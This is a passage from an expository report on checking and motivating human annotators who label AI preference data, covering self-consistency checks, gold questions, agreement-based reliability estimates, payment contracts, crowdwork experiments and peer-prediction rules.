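If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator gives the same answer to a repeated item 95% of the time, and one with an η of 0.8 does so 86% of the time. About 110 repeated items are enough to tell them apart. The company could add these to a week's 1,000 labels without hiring an expert, and fail anyone who contradicted themselves ten times or more.

In Liu and colleagues' simulations, self-consistency checks made fewer errors than even the best possible expert audit across a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was largest on the dataset with the closest comparisons. But the simulated annotators followed the formula exactly, so the result shows only how well the checks could work if the formula accurately described real people.

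The check is much weaker if careful people often change their minds. Liu and colleagues mostly set δ at 0.02 and try values up to 0.2. In the small study described earlier, ten people who repeated comparisons after three days preferred the same response only 68% of the time. If they were all fully careful, δ was 0.64, and it would take about 1,900 repeats to distinguish an η of 1 from an η of 0.8. Some of them may have been careless, which would make δ lower, but the company couldn't tell from their answers alone. For example, a fully careful annotator whose δ is 0.2 and a perfectly stable one whose η is 0.8 would both agree with themselves 90% of the time. The company would have to estimate δ from people it already knows to be careful, working on the same kind of item.

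How well the check works also depends on why opinion on an item is divided. Suppose careful annotators choose the firm landlord message 70% of the time because 70% of them always prefer it. Each will then repeat their choice, and the check works well. But if every annotator leans towards the firm message and chooses it 70% of the time, a careful annotator will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time, which is no better than the agreement between an annotator and an expert. The ten people were less consistent on comparisons they found close. The check may therefore lose much of its power on ambiguous items, where Liu and colleagues expect it to help most.

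The formula also assumes that an annotator is either careful both times or careless both times on a given item, which may make the check look weaker than it is. If lapses happen independently, a match is informative only when both judgements are careful, so η² replaces η. At an η of 0.8, self-agreement then falls to 79%, and about 40 repeats are enough.

| Check | Agreement at η = 1 | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Items needed |
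|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, c = 0.2 | 60% | 58% | 6,500 |
| Known majority preference, c = 0.45 | 72% | 68% | 1,100 |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 64% | 1,900 |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 110 |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.1, independent lapses | 95% | 79% | 40 |

*Approximate number of items per annotator for a 5% chance of error each way.*

### Careless people who never contradict themselves

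All of these figures assume that careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer response passes a self-consistency check with 100% self-agreement, and so looks more careful than a careful annotator who scores 95%. Adding more repeats would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

An annotator who takes the shortcut only on tedious pairs can also pass, because the same pairs will probably look tedious the second time. If they take it on the same fifth of the pairs both times, their self-agreement is 96%. An annotator who takes the shortcut at random is more likely to fail, because a careful answer on one occasion will sometimes contradict the shortcut on the other.

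Annotators who copy from a chatbot can also look highly consistent without reading anything, because the same chatbot will usually give the same verdict on the same pair.

Memory can also inflate self-agreement. An annotator who answers at random, but recognises half of the repeated items and gives the same answers as before, raises their self-agreement from 50% to 75%. The company can leave more time between repeats, though a careful annotator's preferences may change in the meantime. It can also swap the order of the responses, which exposes people who always click on the left.

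Expert audits catch some shortcuts but not others. In the example with a c of 0.2, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 60% of the time. If the expert prefers the longer response on 60% of the items, an annotator who always chooses the longer one will get the same score.

### Gold questions

The company can learn more by mixing gold questions, whose answers it already knows, into the ordinary work and checking how each annotator answers them. In preference annotation, the known answer has to be a choice that nearly every careful reader would make.

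*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* sets out two requirements for gold questions. First, the answer should be clear-cut, because when careful readers could disagree, a wrong answer is weak evidence about effort. In the paper's example, a careful reader could choose either of two competent, rather similar accounts of the history of the bed. Second, gold questions should look like the rest of the work, so that annotators cannot recognize them and take care only on those.

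If careful readers always answer gold questions correctly and careless ones flip a coin, an annotator with an η of 0.8 will miss one in ten. Twenty-nine gold questions would then give the company a 95% chance of catching that person, and it would never fail a fully careful annotator. But if careful readers get 5% of the questions wrong, the company has to distinguish 95% accuracy from 86%, which takes about 110 questions. The paper recommends using a few tens to a hundred.

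In the paper's method, the developer uses a reward model to find suitable questions. For each pair, the model estimates the probability that one response is better, and the developer measures how far that estimate is from one half. The pairs with the estimates farthest from one half, where the model is most certain, become gold questions, which human experts can then screen. The researchers tested this by comparing one reward model's choices with the recorded labels in six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, the model's choices matched the labels on more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth where it was most certain.

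This is cheap, but it can reproduce the reward model's mistakes. If the model has learned to favour longer responses, an annotator who always chooses the longer one may pass. Annotators who copy from chatbots are also likely to pass, because the questions are easy for language models. To catch either group, the developer needs human readers to choose some of the questions.

The two requirements also conflict. The clearest pairs in a dataset are by definition unusual, and someone who skims may still answer them correctly. A second model of effort in the paper shows how much this could matter. Instead of judging each item either carefully or at random, the annotator perceives only a fraction θ of the difference in quality:

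P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here θ is 1 for full care and 0 for coin-flipping. If careful readers choose the better response 99.99% of the time, an annotator working at half care (θ = 0.5) still chooses it 99% of the time, so their answer reveals little about how careful they were. On a pair where careful readers choose the better response 90% of the time, the same annotator falls to 75%. In this model, questions are most informative when about 92% of careful readers choose the better response. A developer worried about skimming should therefore avoid the easiest pairs and accept that careful people will sometimes get a gold question wrong.

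### Better detection or more effort

The paper also reports an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. Each annotator chose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions. In one, a user asked how to make an ex feel bad on social media. One response advised against it and the other explained how to do it.

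The researchers offered a bonus, worth half the basic payment, to anyone who got both gold questions right. They told annotators that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions. The gold questions looked ordinary for 45 of the annotators, while the other 45 saw the same two questions with an extra line identifying them as attention checks and giving the response to select.

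The researchers then compared people's accuracy on the other seven questions, which also had fairly clear answers. Among people given ordinary-looking gold questions, those who got both right averaged 92.2% on the other seven, and those who missed at least one averaged 81.1%. With the instructed questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions therefore separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones somewhat better.

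The paper suggests that they also influenced behaviour more strongly, but the experiment does not show this. Every annotator faced gold questions and could earn the bonus, so there is no way to tell how carefully people would have worked without them. A test that sorted people better without changing how they worked could produce the same larger gap. The evidence for better sorting is also weak. With seven questions per person, the gaps are about 0.8 and 0.5 of a question, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

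Two gold questions are also too few to judge an individual annotator. If the right answers are clear to anyone who reads the questions, an annotator who flips a coin gets both right 25% of the time, and one with an η of 0.8 does so 81% of the time.

There is more direct evidence that gold questions can improve work when workers know about them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) tested visible gold questions in tasks such as marking objects in images. Testing workers both at the start and at regular intervals sustained quality better than doing only one. Adding warnings and bonuses improved quality further. However, feedback on a missed object can teach workers what to look for as well as encourage more effort, and there is no equivalent lesson to teach when they choose between two acceptable messages.

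### How workers can find the gold questions

Gold questions are expensive to write, so companies reuse them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, showed how a group of workers could exploit this. Each worker installs a browser plug-in that turns every question into a short digital fingerprint and sends it to a shared server. The server counts how often each fingerprint appears. The plug-in then marks any question that many more workers have seen than the others, since it is probably gold. The workers never have to share their answers or the text of the questions.

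In one of the researchers' examples, a job has 2,000 ordinary questions, each answered by three workers, and 100 gold questions. Every worker starts with a quiz of ten gold questions, and each later page of ten questions includes one more. After 50 workers have completed the quiz and one page, each gold question has appeared 5.5 times on average, while no ordinary question can appear more than three times.

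*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) simulated the attack on the records of two real jobs. In the simulation, workers answered properly only when the plug-in marked a question as gold. In both jobs, average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above the 70% that workers needed to stay in the job. In the larger job, with 76,183 judgements, workers saved about half their time once the plug-in had collected enough data. In versions of the smaller job with fewer gold questions or fewer answers per question, they finished in a fifth of the original time.

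These simulations assumed that everyone on the job took part in the scheme. If only one worker in ten did, the time saved would be negligible. But preference annotation may be more vulnerable, because developers often buy only one label per item. Any pair that two annotators had both seen would then look like a gold question, so a few people could find the gold questions by comparing pairs in a group chat, without a plug-in.

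Workers who can identify gold questions do not necessarily neglect the others. Checco and colleagues gave some workers a plug-in that correctly flagged every gold question, and gave others none. Both groups judged whether customer reviews mentioned a problem with size or fit. Workers with the plug-in spent longer on the flagged questions, but their accuracy on the unflagged ones did not fall. Their accuracy across whole pages averaged 87.3%, against 79.4% for workers without the plug-in. Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing where the checks were may have made the work less stressful.

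The workers may have behaved better than usual because they knew the plug-in came from the people who had set the task. Workers who had installed it themselves to save time might use it as the simulation assumed. In a third version of the experiment, the plug-in missed some gold questions and gave uncertain results for others, and people worked much as they did without a plug-in.

A company can make the attack harder by using more gold questions, but Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job. Showing the least-used gold questions first made almost no difference in their simulations. Keeping the same workers for longer works better, because each new worker has to take the opening quiz, which exposes more gold questions. Checking for suspiciously fast answers may catch some attackers, but it also penalises honest workers who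 are quick.

### Inferring reliability from overlapping labels

If several annotators judge the same items, a company can use how often they agree with one another to estimate how reliable each of them is, without an expert or any known answers. This method assumes that their errors are independent.

Suppose that each pair has a better response, and that three annotators find it with different but unknown accuracy. For each annotator, let r be twice their accuracy minus one, so that r is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for someone who is always right. Annotators 1 and 2 then agree with probability (1 + r₁r₂)/2. If they agree on 74% of items, r₁r₂ is 0.48. If 1 and 3 agree on 62%, r₁r₃ is 0.24, and if 2 and 3 agree on 59%, r₂r₃ is 0.18. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives r₁² = 0.64. Annotator 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80%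 for annotator 2 and 65% for annotator 3. (This assumes that all three do better than chance.)

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method for such problems in 1979. It handles any number of people and answers, and allows for someone who makes one kind of mistake more often than another. It works as follows:

1. Take the share of votes for each answer as a first estimate of the probability that it is correct.
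2. Treating these estimates as provisional truth, work out how often each annotator gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. Also work out how common each correct answer is.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, so that votes from reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

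In the third step, a reliable minority can outweigh the majority. Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two others who are each right 60% of the time choose B. The first vote multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each of the other two divides them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If A and B start equally likely, the odds end up at 4 to 1 for A, even though B got more votes.

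According to *Blackbox Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, methods of this kind easily detect workers who answer at random. When there are two possible answers, a worker who guesses agrees with everyone else about half the time, so their estimated accuracy falls to about 50% and their votes stop counting. A company that already collects several labels per item can estimate accuracy this way without buying more labels.

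But like the reliability weights described earlier, these estimates can treat a shortcut that most annotators share as the correct answer, and give lower scores to people who read carefully. Colluding workers could produce the same result deliberately. Checco and colleagues note that colluders might agree on a rule, such as always choosing the first option, so that their answers don't look random.

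Honest people with unusual tastes do worse still. Suppose a careful annotator prefers blunt replies and disagrees with the inferred answer on 80% of items. The method treats this person as wrong 80% of the time, so it counts each of their votes for a blunt reply as evidence that the gentler one is better.

A company can reduce this problem by using the method only on items with a defensible right answer, or by estimating separate patterns for groups of annotators with different tastes. It could also add a self-consistency check to distinguish annotators who consistently disagree with others from those who answer at random.

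### From an audit score to a payment

An audit affects effort only if annotators expect it to have consequences. Liu and colleagues compare two simple contracts. Under a bonus contract, annotators receive a basic payment plus a fixed bonus if their audit score reaches a pass mark. Under a linear contract, their pay rises steadily with the score. The researchers then examine how close each contract brings the company to the ideal result it could achieve if it saw η directly.

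For n audited items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

bonus: 1/√(I × n × log n)

linear: 1/(I × n)

where I = c²/(1 − c²η²) measures how much each audited item reveals about effort. For a self-consistency check, 1 − δ takes the place of c. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract of any kind can improve on the linear contract's rate. If a company increases its audit from 100 items to 400, the shortfall falls to about 25% of its previous size under linear pay, and to about 44% under a bonus.

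Under a bonus scheme, one unlucky answer can cost an annotator the entire bonus, while under linear pay it costs them only a small part of their income. The company therefore has to pay risk-averse annotators more to accept a bonus scheme.

Better audits also let annotators reduce their effort towards the pass mark. Suppose a company uses repeated items with a δ of 0.1 and sets the mark at 86%, the average score for an η of 0.8. With 100 repeats, an annotator needs an η of about 0.90 for a 95% chance of passing, because luck strongly affects the score. With 1,000 repeats, an η of about 0.84 is enough. Any care beyond that earns almost nothing, so a self-interested annotator will settle just above the mark. The company can get more effort by raising the mark.

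Bonuses looked better in previous theory. Liu and colleagues explain that when a worker can choose only among a few distinct levels of effort, the shortfall under a bonus contract shrinks exponentially as the audit grows, because an audit can quickly distinguish an η of 1 from an η of 0.5. But annotators can also cut back by one item in a hundred, which is very hard to detect.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* notes that linear pay gives the company less control over annotators' effort than a bonus for reaching a pass mark, which keeps effort near a known level. A company that mainly wants to prevent very poor work might reasonably prefer the bonus, which is also easier to explain.

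The choice of audit can matter more than the choice of contract. For a target η of 0.9, an expert audit with c = 0.2 has I ≈ 0.04, while a self-consistency check with δ = 0.1 has I ≈ 2.4. Under linear pay, the expert audit would need about 57 times as many items to get equally close to the ideal. If the company pays $1 for each match on 100 audited items, an annotator who flips coins expects to earn $50 under either audit. An annotator who takes full care expects to earn $60 under the expert audit and $95 under the self-consistency check.

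These results assume that annotators know the payment rule, understand how effort affects their score, and weigh money against tedium as in the model. They also assume that the score rises with effort. But an annotator who always picks the longer response earns the full $100 from the self-consistency check, $5 more than a fully careful annotator, so this payment rule would encourage the shortcut.

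The company could instead use 50 repeated items and 50 gold questions, with the longer response correct in half of the gold questions. If careful annotators score 95% on both, they still earn $95. A coin-flipper earns $50, and someone who always chooses the longer response earns $75. An annotator who copies a chatbot could still earn as much as a careful one, unless the gold questions include pairs where chatbots choose the wrong response.

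## Trials of pay, feedback and accountability with online workers

A payment rule based on audits improves labels only if people respond to it as the theory assumes. Researchers have tested such responses mainly on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where they can post a short task, vary its terms at random and score the results. Average quality can rise in these trials because people try harder or because careless workers leave. A developer may welcome either, but comparing completion rates under different terms helps researchers distinguish greater effort from the loss of careless workers.

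### When money buys better work

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. In one experiment, workers reordered shuffled traffic-camera images taken two seconds apart. According to The Penn Gazette, which covered a talk by Watts, the researchers divided people among three pay grades. Better-paid people did more sorting but were no more accurate, and those already doing poor work did more of it.

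The magazine describes the extra money as a bonus for accuracy, but other researchers describe it as a fixed payment for each completed task. If it was fixed, workers had a financial reason to do more tasks but not to do each one better, as is true of annotators on piece rates. Workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they may not have felt any better paid. In the other experiment, people searched for words in a jumble of letters. Paying only for completed puzzles produced better work for less money than paying for each word found.

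Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that money can improve quality under some conditions. They planted 20 spelling mistakes in short articles and asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find them. Everyone accepted the task for 50 cents before seeing the terms for their group. Some saw no mention of a bonus, some received an extra $1 whatever they found, and some could earn the $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.

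Both bonuses raised the average number of mistakes found by 1.3, or 6.5% of the total. The number of people who finished did not differ significantly between groups, so workers probably tried harder. Only about half the workers earned the conditional bonus, so it cost an average of 47 cents per worker, compared with $1 for the unconditional one.

Even so, the money might have been better spent on a second reader. For about the same total, a requester could hire two people at 50 cents each and count a mistake as found if either reported it. If each independently found half the mistakes, together they would find three-quarters. This doesn't work for preference labels, because when two annotators disagree, their labels don't show which of them is right.

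Ho and colleagues also told half the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their basic payment. The first mistake was near the top of the article. Among workers with no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average, a drop slightly larger than the increase from a bonus. Without the guarantee, these workers had apparently been careful partly because they feared the requester would reject their work, which would lose them the payment and damage their approval rating.

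The researchers added this fear to the economists' single-worker model. In their version, a worker chooses the quality q that maximises

p × P(base payment | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost of producing that quality. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose a worker thinks that taking care raises the chance of acceptance from 85% to 95%. Care is then worth 5 cents when the base payment is 50 cents and 15 cents when it is $1.50, so higher flat pay can improve quality. It is worth nothing if the payment is guaranteed. An annotator who is sure that nobody can tell a careful label from a coin flip has no more financial reason to take care at $50 an hour than at $15.

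Ho and colleagues suggest that higher pay gave workers in earlier trials little reason to do more, because either the tasks were easy or the instructions made clear how much work was enough. This may explain why Mason and Watts found no improvement.

### How large a bonus, and for which tasks

In further proofreading trials, a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while larger bonuses helped, with diminishing returns. Bonuses for finding 25% or 75% of the errors others found brought similar gains, although the evidence for the lower target was weaker. A target of 100% brought no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up.

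Workers asked to find 25% of the mistakes found 1.9 more on average than workers asked to find five. There were 20 mistakes, so the two targets were equal, but the workers did not know the total. Uncertainty about the standard may have led those with the percentage target to do more than they needed to. On a long annotation project, an unclear standard may have the opposite effect.

The size of the bonus may also have mattered in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011), which compared financial and social incentives on a single content-analysis task. Most of the incentives had weak effects on accuracy, which varied considerably with the difficulty of the task. Ho and colleagues count 14 schemes in the trial and point out that its performance bonuses were only 3 cents on a base of 30 cents.

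Workers in Shaw and colleagues' trial were more accurate when they had to think about how their peers would answer and had money at stake. Thinking about other people's answers could make someone read more closely, or just make them better at guessing the majority view. The result could also be due to chance, because the trial tested many schemes. If 13 useless schemes each had a 5% chance of appearing to work, and the tests were independent, at least one would appear to work about half the time.

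Ho and colleagues found that even a generous bonus did not always improve workers' accuracy. A $1 bonus made no significant difference when 220 workers transcribed handwriting, probably because people without a bonus already got 95% of the words right. It also failed to help when 400 workers transcribed short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75%, which left plenty of room to improve, but trying harder apparently did not help people understand the words.

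In both of these tasks, workers who took longer did no better, but in proofreading, workers found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent. The researchers therefore recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether slower workers do better work. If they don't, a bonus is unlikely to help. The pilot is only a guide, because conscientious or skilled people may take longer and do better for other reasons.

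### Purpose and instructions

Annotators often don't know who will use their labels or why. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested whether people work better when their task has a purpose. They hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India to mark the centres of cells in medical images, without telling them that the job was an experiment. One group learned that they were helping researchers identify tumour cells. A second group marked "objects of interest" with no explanation. The rest also got no explanation and had to acknowledge that the researchers would not keep their work.

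| Condition | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within two pixels of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping cancer research | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| No explanation | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| Work discarded | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

*Results from Chandler and Kapelner. Accuracy is the average over workers who labelled at least one image.*

When workers knew the purpose of the task, more of them took part and kept going as the payment fell from 10 cents for the first image to 2 cents for later ones, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Discarding the work had little effect on how much people did but lowered their accuracy, by 7.2 percentage points in the main analysis, which gave more weight to people who labelled many images.

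Dropout could have affected these comparisons. Chandler and Kapelner presume that the workers who quit after the warning would have done worse than those who stayed. If so, the true loss of accuracy was larger than measured. The tumour-cell group may have retained some careless workers who would otherwise have left, and their work could have hidden an improvement among the rest.

Discarding the work made the job pointless, but it also meant that nobody would check the result. Workers in this group who completed the final survey did not rate the task as less meaningful than workers who were given no explanation, so the lack of checking may have mattered more. A developer who tells annotators that their labels will make a model safer may therefore get more labels for the same money, but not necessarily more careful ones.

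People still took care over work that nobody would keep, placing 88% of their marks within five pixels of the target, compared with 90% for people who were given no explanation. Similarly, in laboratory studies of shouting and rope-pulling, effort fell when nobody could judge it but stayed well above zero.

Clearer instructions can improve accuracy more than bonus pay does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) gave 307 online workers an image-labelling task with clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard. Some received £4.50, while others could earn a further £3 for accuracy. Workers with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with the vague standard, while the bonus improved accuracy by 3%. The group with both clear rules and the bonus was the most accurate, at about 87%.

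That group also took the longest, at 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the group with neither rules nor a bonus. For each extra unit of labour cost, the rules improved accuracy more than the bonus did. Workers also found the rules more helpful and had trouble with fewer images.

Rules also prevent honest mistakes, so this does not mean that they made people try harder. When annotators are asked for their preferences, rules can replace their view with the developer's.

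### An audience of other workers

Workers had less reason to expect scrutiny when their payment was guaranteed or their work was discarded, and quality fell in both cases. Other trials added scrutiny by showing workers information about each other. In *Motivating crowds using social facilitation and social transparency*, Huang and Fu found that people produced more image labels when they could compare their labels with another worker's, and still more when the two also shared demographic information.

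In a related trial that bears more directly on social loafing, researchers paired otherwise anonymous workers and asked them to share details such as their names and nationalities. Those who did so performed significantly better. When pay depended only on the pair's joint result, sharing these details could offset loafing by making people feel accountable to their partners. This did not require the employer to see more of anyone's work, so the gain is hard to explain by reduced shirking alone.

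An annotator in a pool of 5,000 has no partner who would be let down by careless work. A vendor could create small teams whose members know one another, but it would have to protect their privacy and keep them from coordinating their answers. Knowing teammates' demographic details could also change what annotators choose to say about a political question, even if they read it just as carefully.

*Working in Pairs* (2018) found that workers produced significantly higher-quality work when they could communicate with a peer than when they worked independently. The tasks were image labelling, reading text in images, transcribing audio and analysing nutrition. But talking to a peer had little effect on how well workers later did the same type of task alone.

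Part of this gain may have come from shared knowledge, since a partner who recognises a word spoken in an unfamiliar accent can help in a way that a bonus cannot. In preference labelling, discussion could help annotators notice a factual error, but it could also persuade one of them to abandon a legitimate minority view. Their two labels would then count as separate votes even though they were no longer independent.

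Workers can also inspect each other's work. *Crowd Guilds* (2017) reports a two-week field experiment that randomly assigned 300 Mechanical Turk workers to a conventional arrangement or to a guild whose members certified each other's quality through double-blind review. The guild's reputation scores matched workers' true quality more closely than the conventional scores did.

This result is about how accurate reputations are, not whether the work improved. A more accurate score could still help a vendor decide whom to keep, and it gives people a reason to protect their standing if better assignments depend on it. For preference labels, though, a reviewer might mark down an annotator just for having different taste, and double-blind review would not prevent that.

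Feedback has a similar limit. Regular testing helped sustain quality in the trials of visible gold questions described earlier, but an annotator would learn only the examiner's preferences from feedback on a choice between two good poems.

Written reasons would give reviewers more to examine, but chatbots can write them, and the experiment with swapped responses showed that people can invent them. A vendor that introduced them would need to test whether they make annotators read more closely before choosing.

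### When control lowers quality

A preregistered trial on Mechanical Turk, run in two rounds in 2018 and 2020, found that a badly chosen check can backfire. Its 693 workers looked at pictures of lacrosse matches and either entered five details about each or marked it unreadable. They completed 20 pictures for a guaranteed $1. Half then did 20 more on the same terms. The others learned that a computer would count the pictures they marked unreadable, and that they would earn nothing if they marked more than eight.

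The limit reduced unnecessary skipping but increased mistakes. After adjusting for earlier performance, workers under the limit transcribed an average of 0.7 fewer pictures correctly than the others, a loss of 5.5%. Replacing a skipped picture with a wrong answer would not have changed the number they got right, so the loss must have come from pictures they would otherwise have transcribed correctly.

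The more diligent people, who had spent longer than average on the first set, reduced their output by 8.7%, while the rest showed no significant change. The loss was greatest on the hardest third of the pictures, at 20.5%. Few people left after learning the terms, and the numbers were similar in both groups, so departures are unlikely to explain the result.

The researchers deliberately made the limit easy to evade so they could isolate any harm caused by control. Someone who didn't want to read a picture could mark it as readable and type nonsense. A minimum reading time for preference labels would have the same weakness, since an annotator can leave two responses on the screen without reading them. The vendor would see longer times and might conclude that the rule had worked.

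The trial also introduced the check partway through a job, so workers may have taken it as a sign of distrust. People who accept a job knowing how the employer will check their work might not react this way. The trial did not test software that takes screenshots or records activity, which could provoke more resentment or catch more shirking.

Other evidence is more favourable to control. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* found little evidence that control does harm in data from nearly 3,000 households. Workers responded to kindness, but they worked hardest when rewards depended on what they did. Other field studies have found that monitoring improves work that has only one measurable part. When a job has several parts, workers may do better on the monitored part and worse on the others.

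Goodwill may also depend on how long people work together. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment on oDesk, a site for longer freelance jobs, in which people hired at $3 an hour received a surprise raise to $4. They did better work than people who had expected either $3 or $4 from the start. Ho and colleagues then tested surprise pay on Mechanical Turk, where people compared pairs of images for about nine minutes. A surprise $1 worked no better than the same money announced in advance, and a bonus for accuracy worked better than both.

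A change in pay can affect the quality of work even when the level of pay does not. In a trial by Yin and others, bonuses of 4 to 32 cents on a 1-cent task all produced similar quality. But people did better on the second of two tasks when its bonus was larger than the first task's, and worse when it was smaller. If annotators react the same way, a vendor that renews a project at a lower rate may get less careful labels than one that paid the lower rate all along.

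### Keeping chatbots out

Chatbots make it harder to reward quality, because they can produce better work than the person using them. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to discourage workers from using them. The researchers asked 720 Prolific workers to summarise a medical abstract and divided them among nine versions of the task. Some workers read a direct request not to use a language model, some read an indirect request to write in their own words, and some read no request. The researchers also showed the abstract as ordinary text, as an image, or with copying and pasting disabled.

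| Request | No barrier | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

*Estimated share of summaries written with a language model, from Veselovsky and colleagues.*

Requests and barriers worked best together. Each cell of the table represents about 80 people and could be off by several percentage points, so small differences between cells mean little. Across the whole trial, the indirect request had no significant effect on the software's estimate. Asking people afterwards was unreliable. Of 31 workers whose speed or pasted text strongly suggested a chatbot, only 11 admitted using one.

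Preventing chatbot use meant that summaries kept fewer of the important keywords. Summaries that appeared to come from a chatbot kept 40% of them, compared with 31% for those that appeared human. Among the human-looking summaries, the direct request not to use one lowered keyword retention by 6.2%. The request may have discouraged people, but it may also have led weaker writers who would have used a chatbot to write for themselves, which would make the average human summary worse even if nobody tried less hard.

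All workers received the same hourly rate, so the trial did not test pay as a deterrent. A bonus for keeping keywords would probably have rewarded chatbot use, just as an audit bonus can reward annotators who copy from chatbots.

The barriers date from July 2023. Chatbots can now read images, so an annotator can photograph the screen with a phone and give the picture to one. Disabling copy and paste also removes a clue that researchers could have used to detect cheating.

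### From right answers to preferences

*Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* points out that the studies in which pay improved performance relied on objective criteria, such as whether a word is misspelt or a mark falls on a cell, which social scientists often lack. Developers also lack them when they ask which of two competent answers is better. A bonus for matching an expert's choice in these comparisons may encourage annotators to study the expert's taste instead of the responses.

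The 2025 trial in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* used preference labels, but its items resembled questions with right answers. The researchers took the ordinary items from a safety dataset, keeping only pairs for which a trained model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%. This let them measure accuracy but removed the close comparisons on which careful people disagree.

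A developer could begin with the pilot that Ho and colleagues recommend, paying annotators a flat rate and planting errors for careful readers to find. If annotators who read for longer catch more errors, a bonus may be worth testing in a randomised trial that also includes close comparisons. The developer should also count how many annotators leave, since a stricter audit might drive out careful people who dislike it along with careless ones.

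Workers' reactions to purpose, partners and distrust don't obviously depend on the task having a right answer, so they may carry over to model feedback more easily than the effects of accuracy bonuses. But most of these tasks, like those in the laboratory, were far shorter than a commercial project. The effects in the table come from different tasks and measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

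| Design | What it makes visible | Measured effect | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher flat pay | Nothing new | 1.3 more of 20 spelling mistakes found; no gain in accuracy at sorting images | $1 more on a 50-cent task | Buys only quantity if workers see no link between care and payment |
| Accuracy bonus | Performance on scored items | 1.3 more of 20 mistakes found; no clear gain in transcription | About 47 cents more on a 50-cent task | Fails if the bonus is tiny or extra effort doesn't help |
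| Clear rules | What the requester counts as correct | 14% higher accuracy than with a vague standard | Time to write and apply the rules | Can suppress annotators' own preferences |
| Stated purpose | Why the work matters | 8.5 percentage points more people labelled five or more images; no significant gain in accuracy | Little | More work without more care |
| Contact with a partner | Another worker's labels or identity | More image labels; can offset loafing under joint pay | Some loss of privacy | Partners may influence each other's answers |
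| Discussion in pairs | A partner's reasoning | Better work on several kinds of task | Two people's time | Little lasting effect; votes are no longer independent |
| Peer-reviewed reputation | Colleagues' view of past work | More accurate reputation scores | Reviewers' time | Can penalise unusual taste |
| Visible gold questions with feedback | Mistakes on known items | Quality held up better with regular testing | Writing and replacing questions | Little to teach when both answers are acceptable |
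| Limit on skipped items | How often workers skip | 5.5% fewer correct pictures | Little to run | Diligent workers do worse; others can evade it |
| Direct request plus a barrier to chatbots | Little, and it can hide copying | Estimated chatbot use fell from 28% to 16% | Less informative human summaries | Workers can use a phone or a model that reads images |
| Written reasons | A stated basis for each choice | Untested in the trials above | Time to write and review | Chatbots can write them; people can invent them |

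## Paying annotators for agreeing with one another

An accuracy bonus requires a known correct answer, and hiring experts or writing gold questions to provide one is expensive. A developer that gives the same items to several annotators could instead pay them more when their answers match. Researchers call such payment rules peer prediction. They are meant to reward careful reading when nobody knows the correct answer.

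### Plain agreement

The simplest rule pays two annotators whenever they choose the same response. In the ESP Game, for example, two strangers look at the same picture and score by typing the same word. Waggoner and Chen, in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, treat the game's practical success as a paradox, because the payment rules theorists had designed needed much stronger assumptions.

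Part of the explanation may be that a picture can suggest hundreds of words, so players who have not looked at it will seldom match. Annotators usually choose between only two responses. Suppose two careful annotators each independently find the better response 80% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time. Two annotators who always choose the first response agree every time. At $1 per match, 100 shared items earn the careful annotators $68 each and the careless ones $100 each.

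### Paying only for agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the reward for always giving the same answer. People who have read the same item should agree on it more often than they agree on two unrelated items. People who always click on the first response agree equally often in both cases. The rule works as follows:

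1. Give two annotators at least one item in common, and at least one item each that the other does not judge. Do not tell them which items they share, or with whom.
2. On a shared item, award 1 point if they choose the same response and 0 if they do not.
3. From the items they do not share, work out how often each annotator chooses the first response. Call these shares f₁ and f₂.
4. Subtract the agreement that two people with these habits would reach by chance.

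The score for a shared item is therefore

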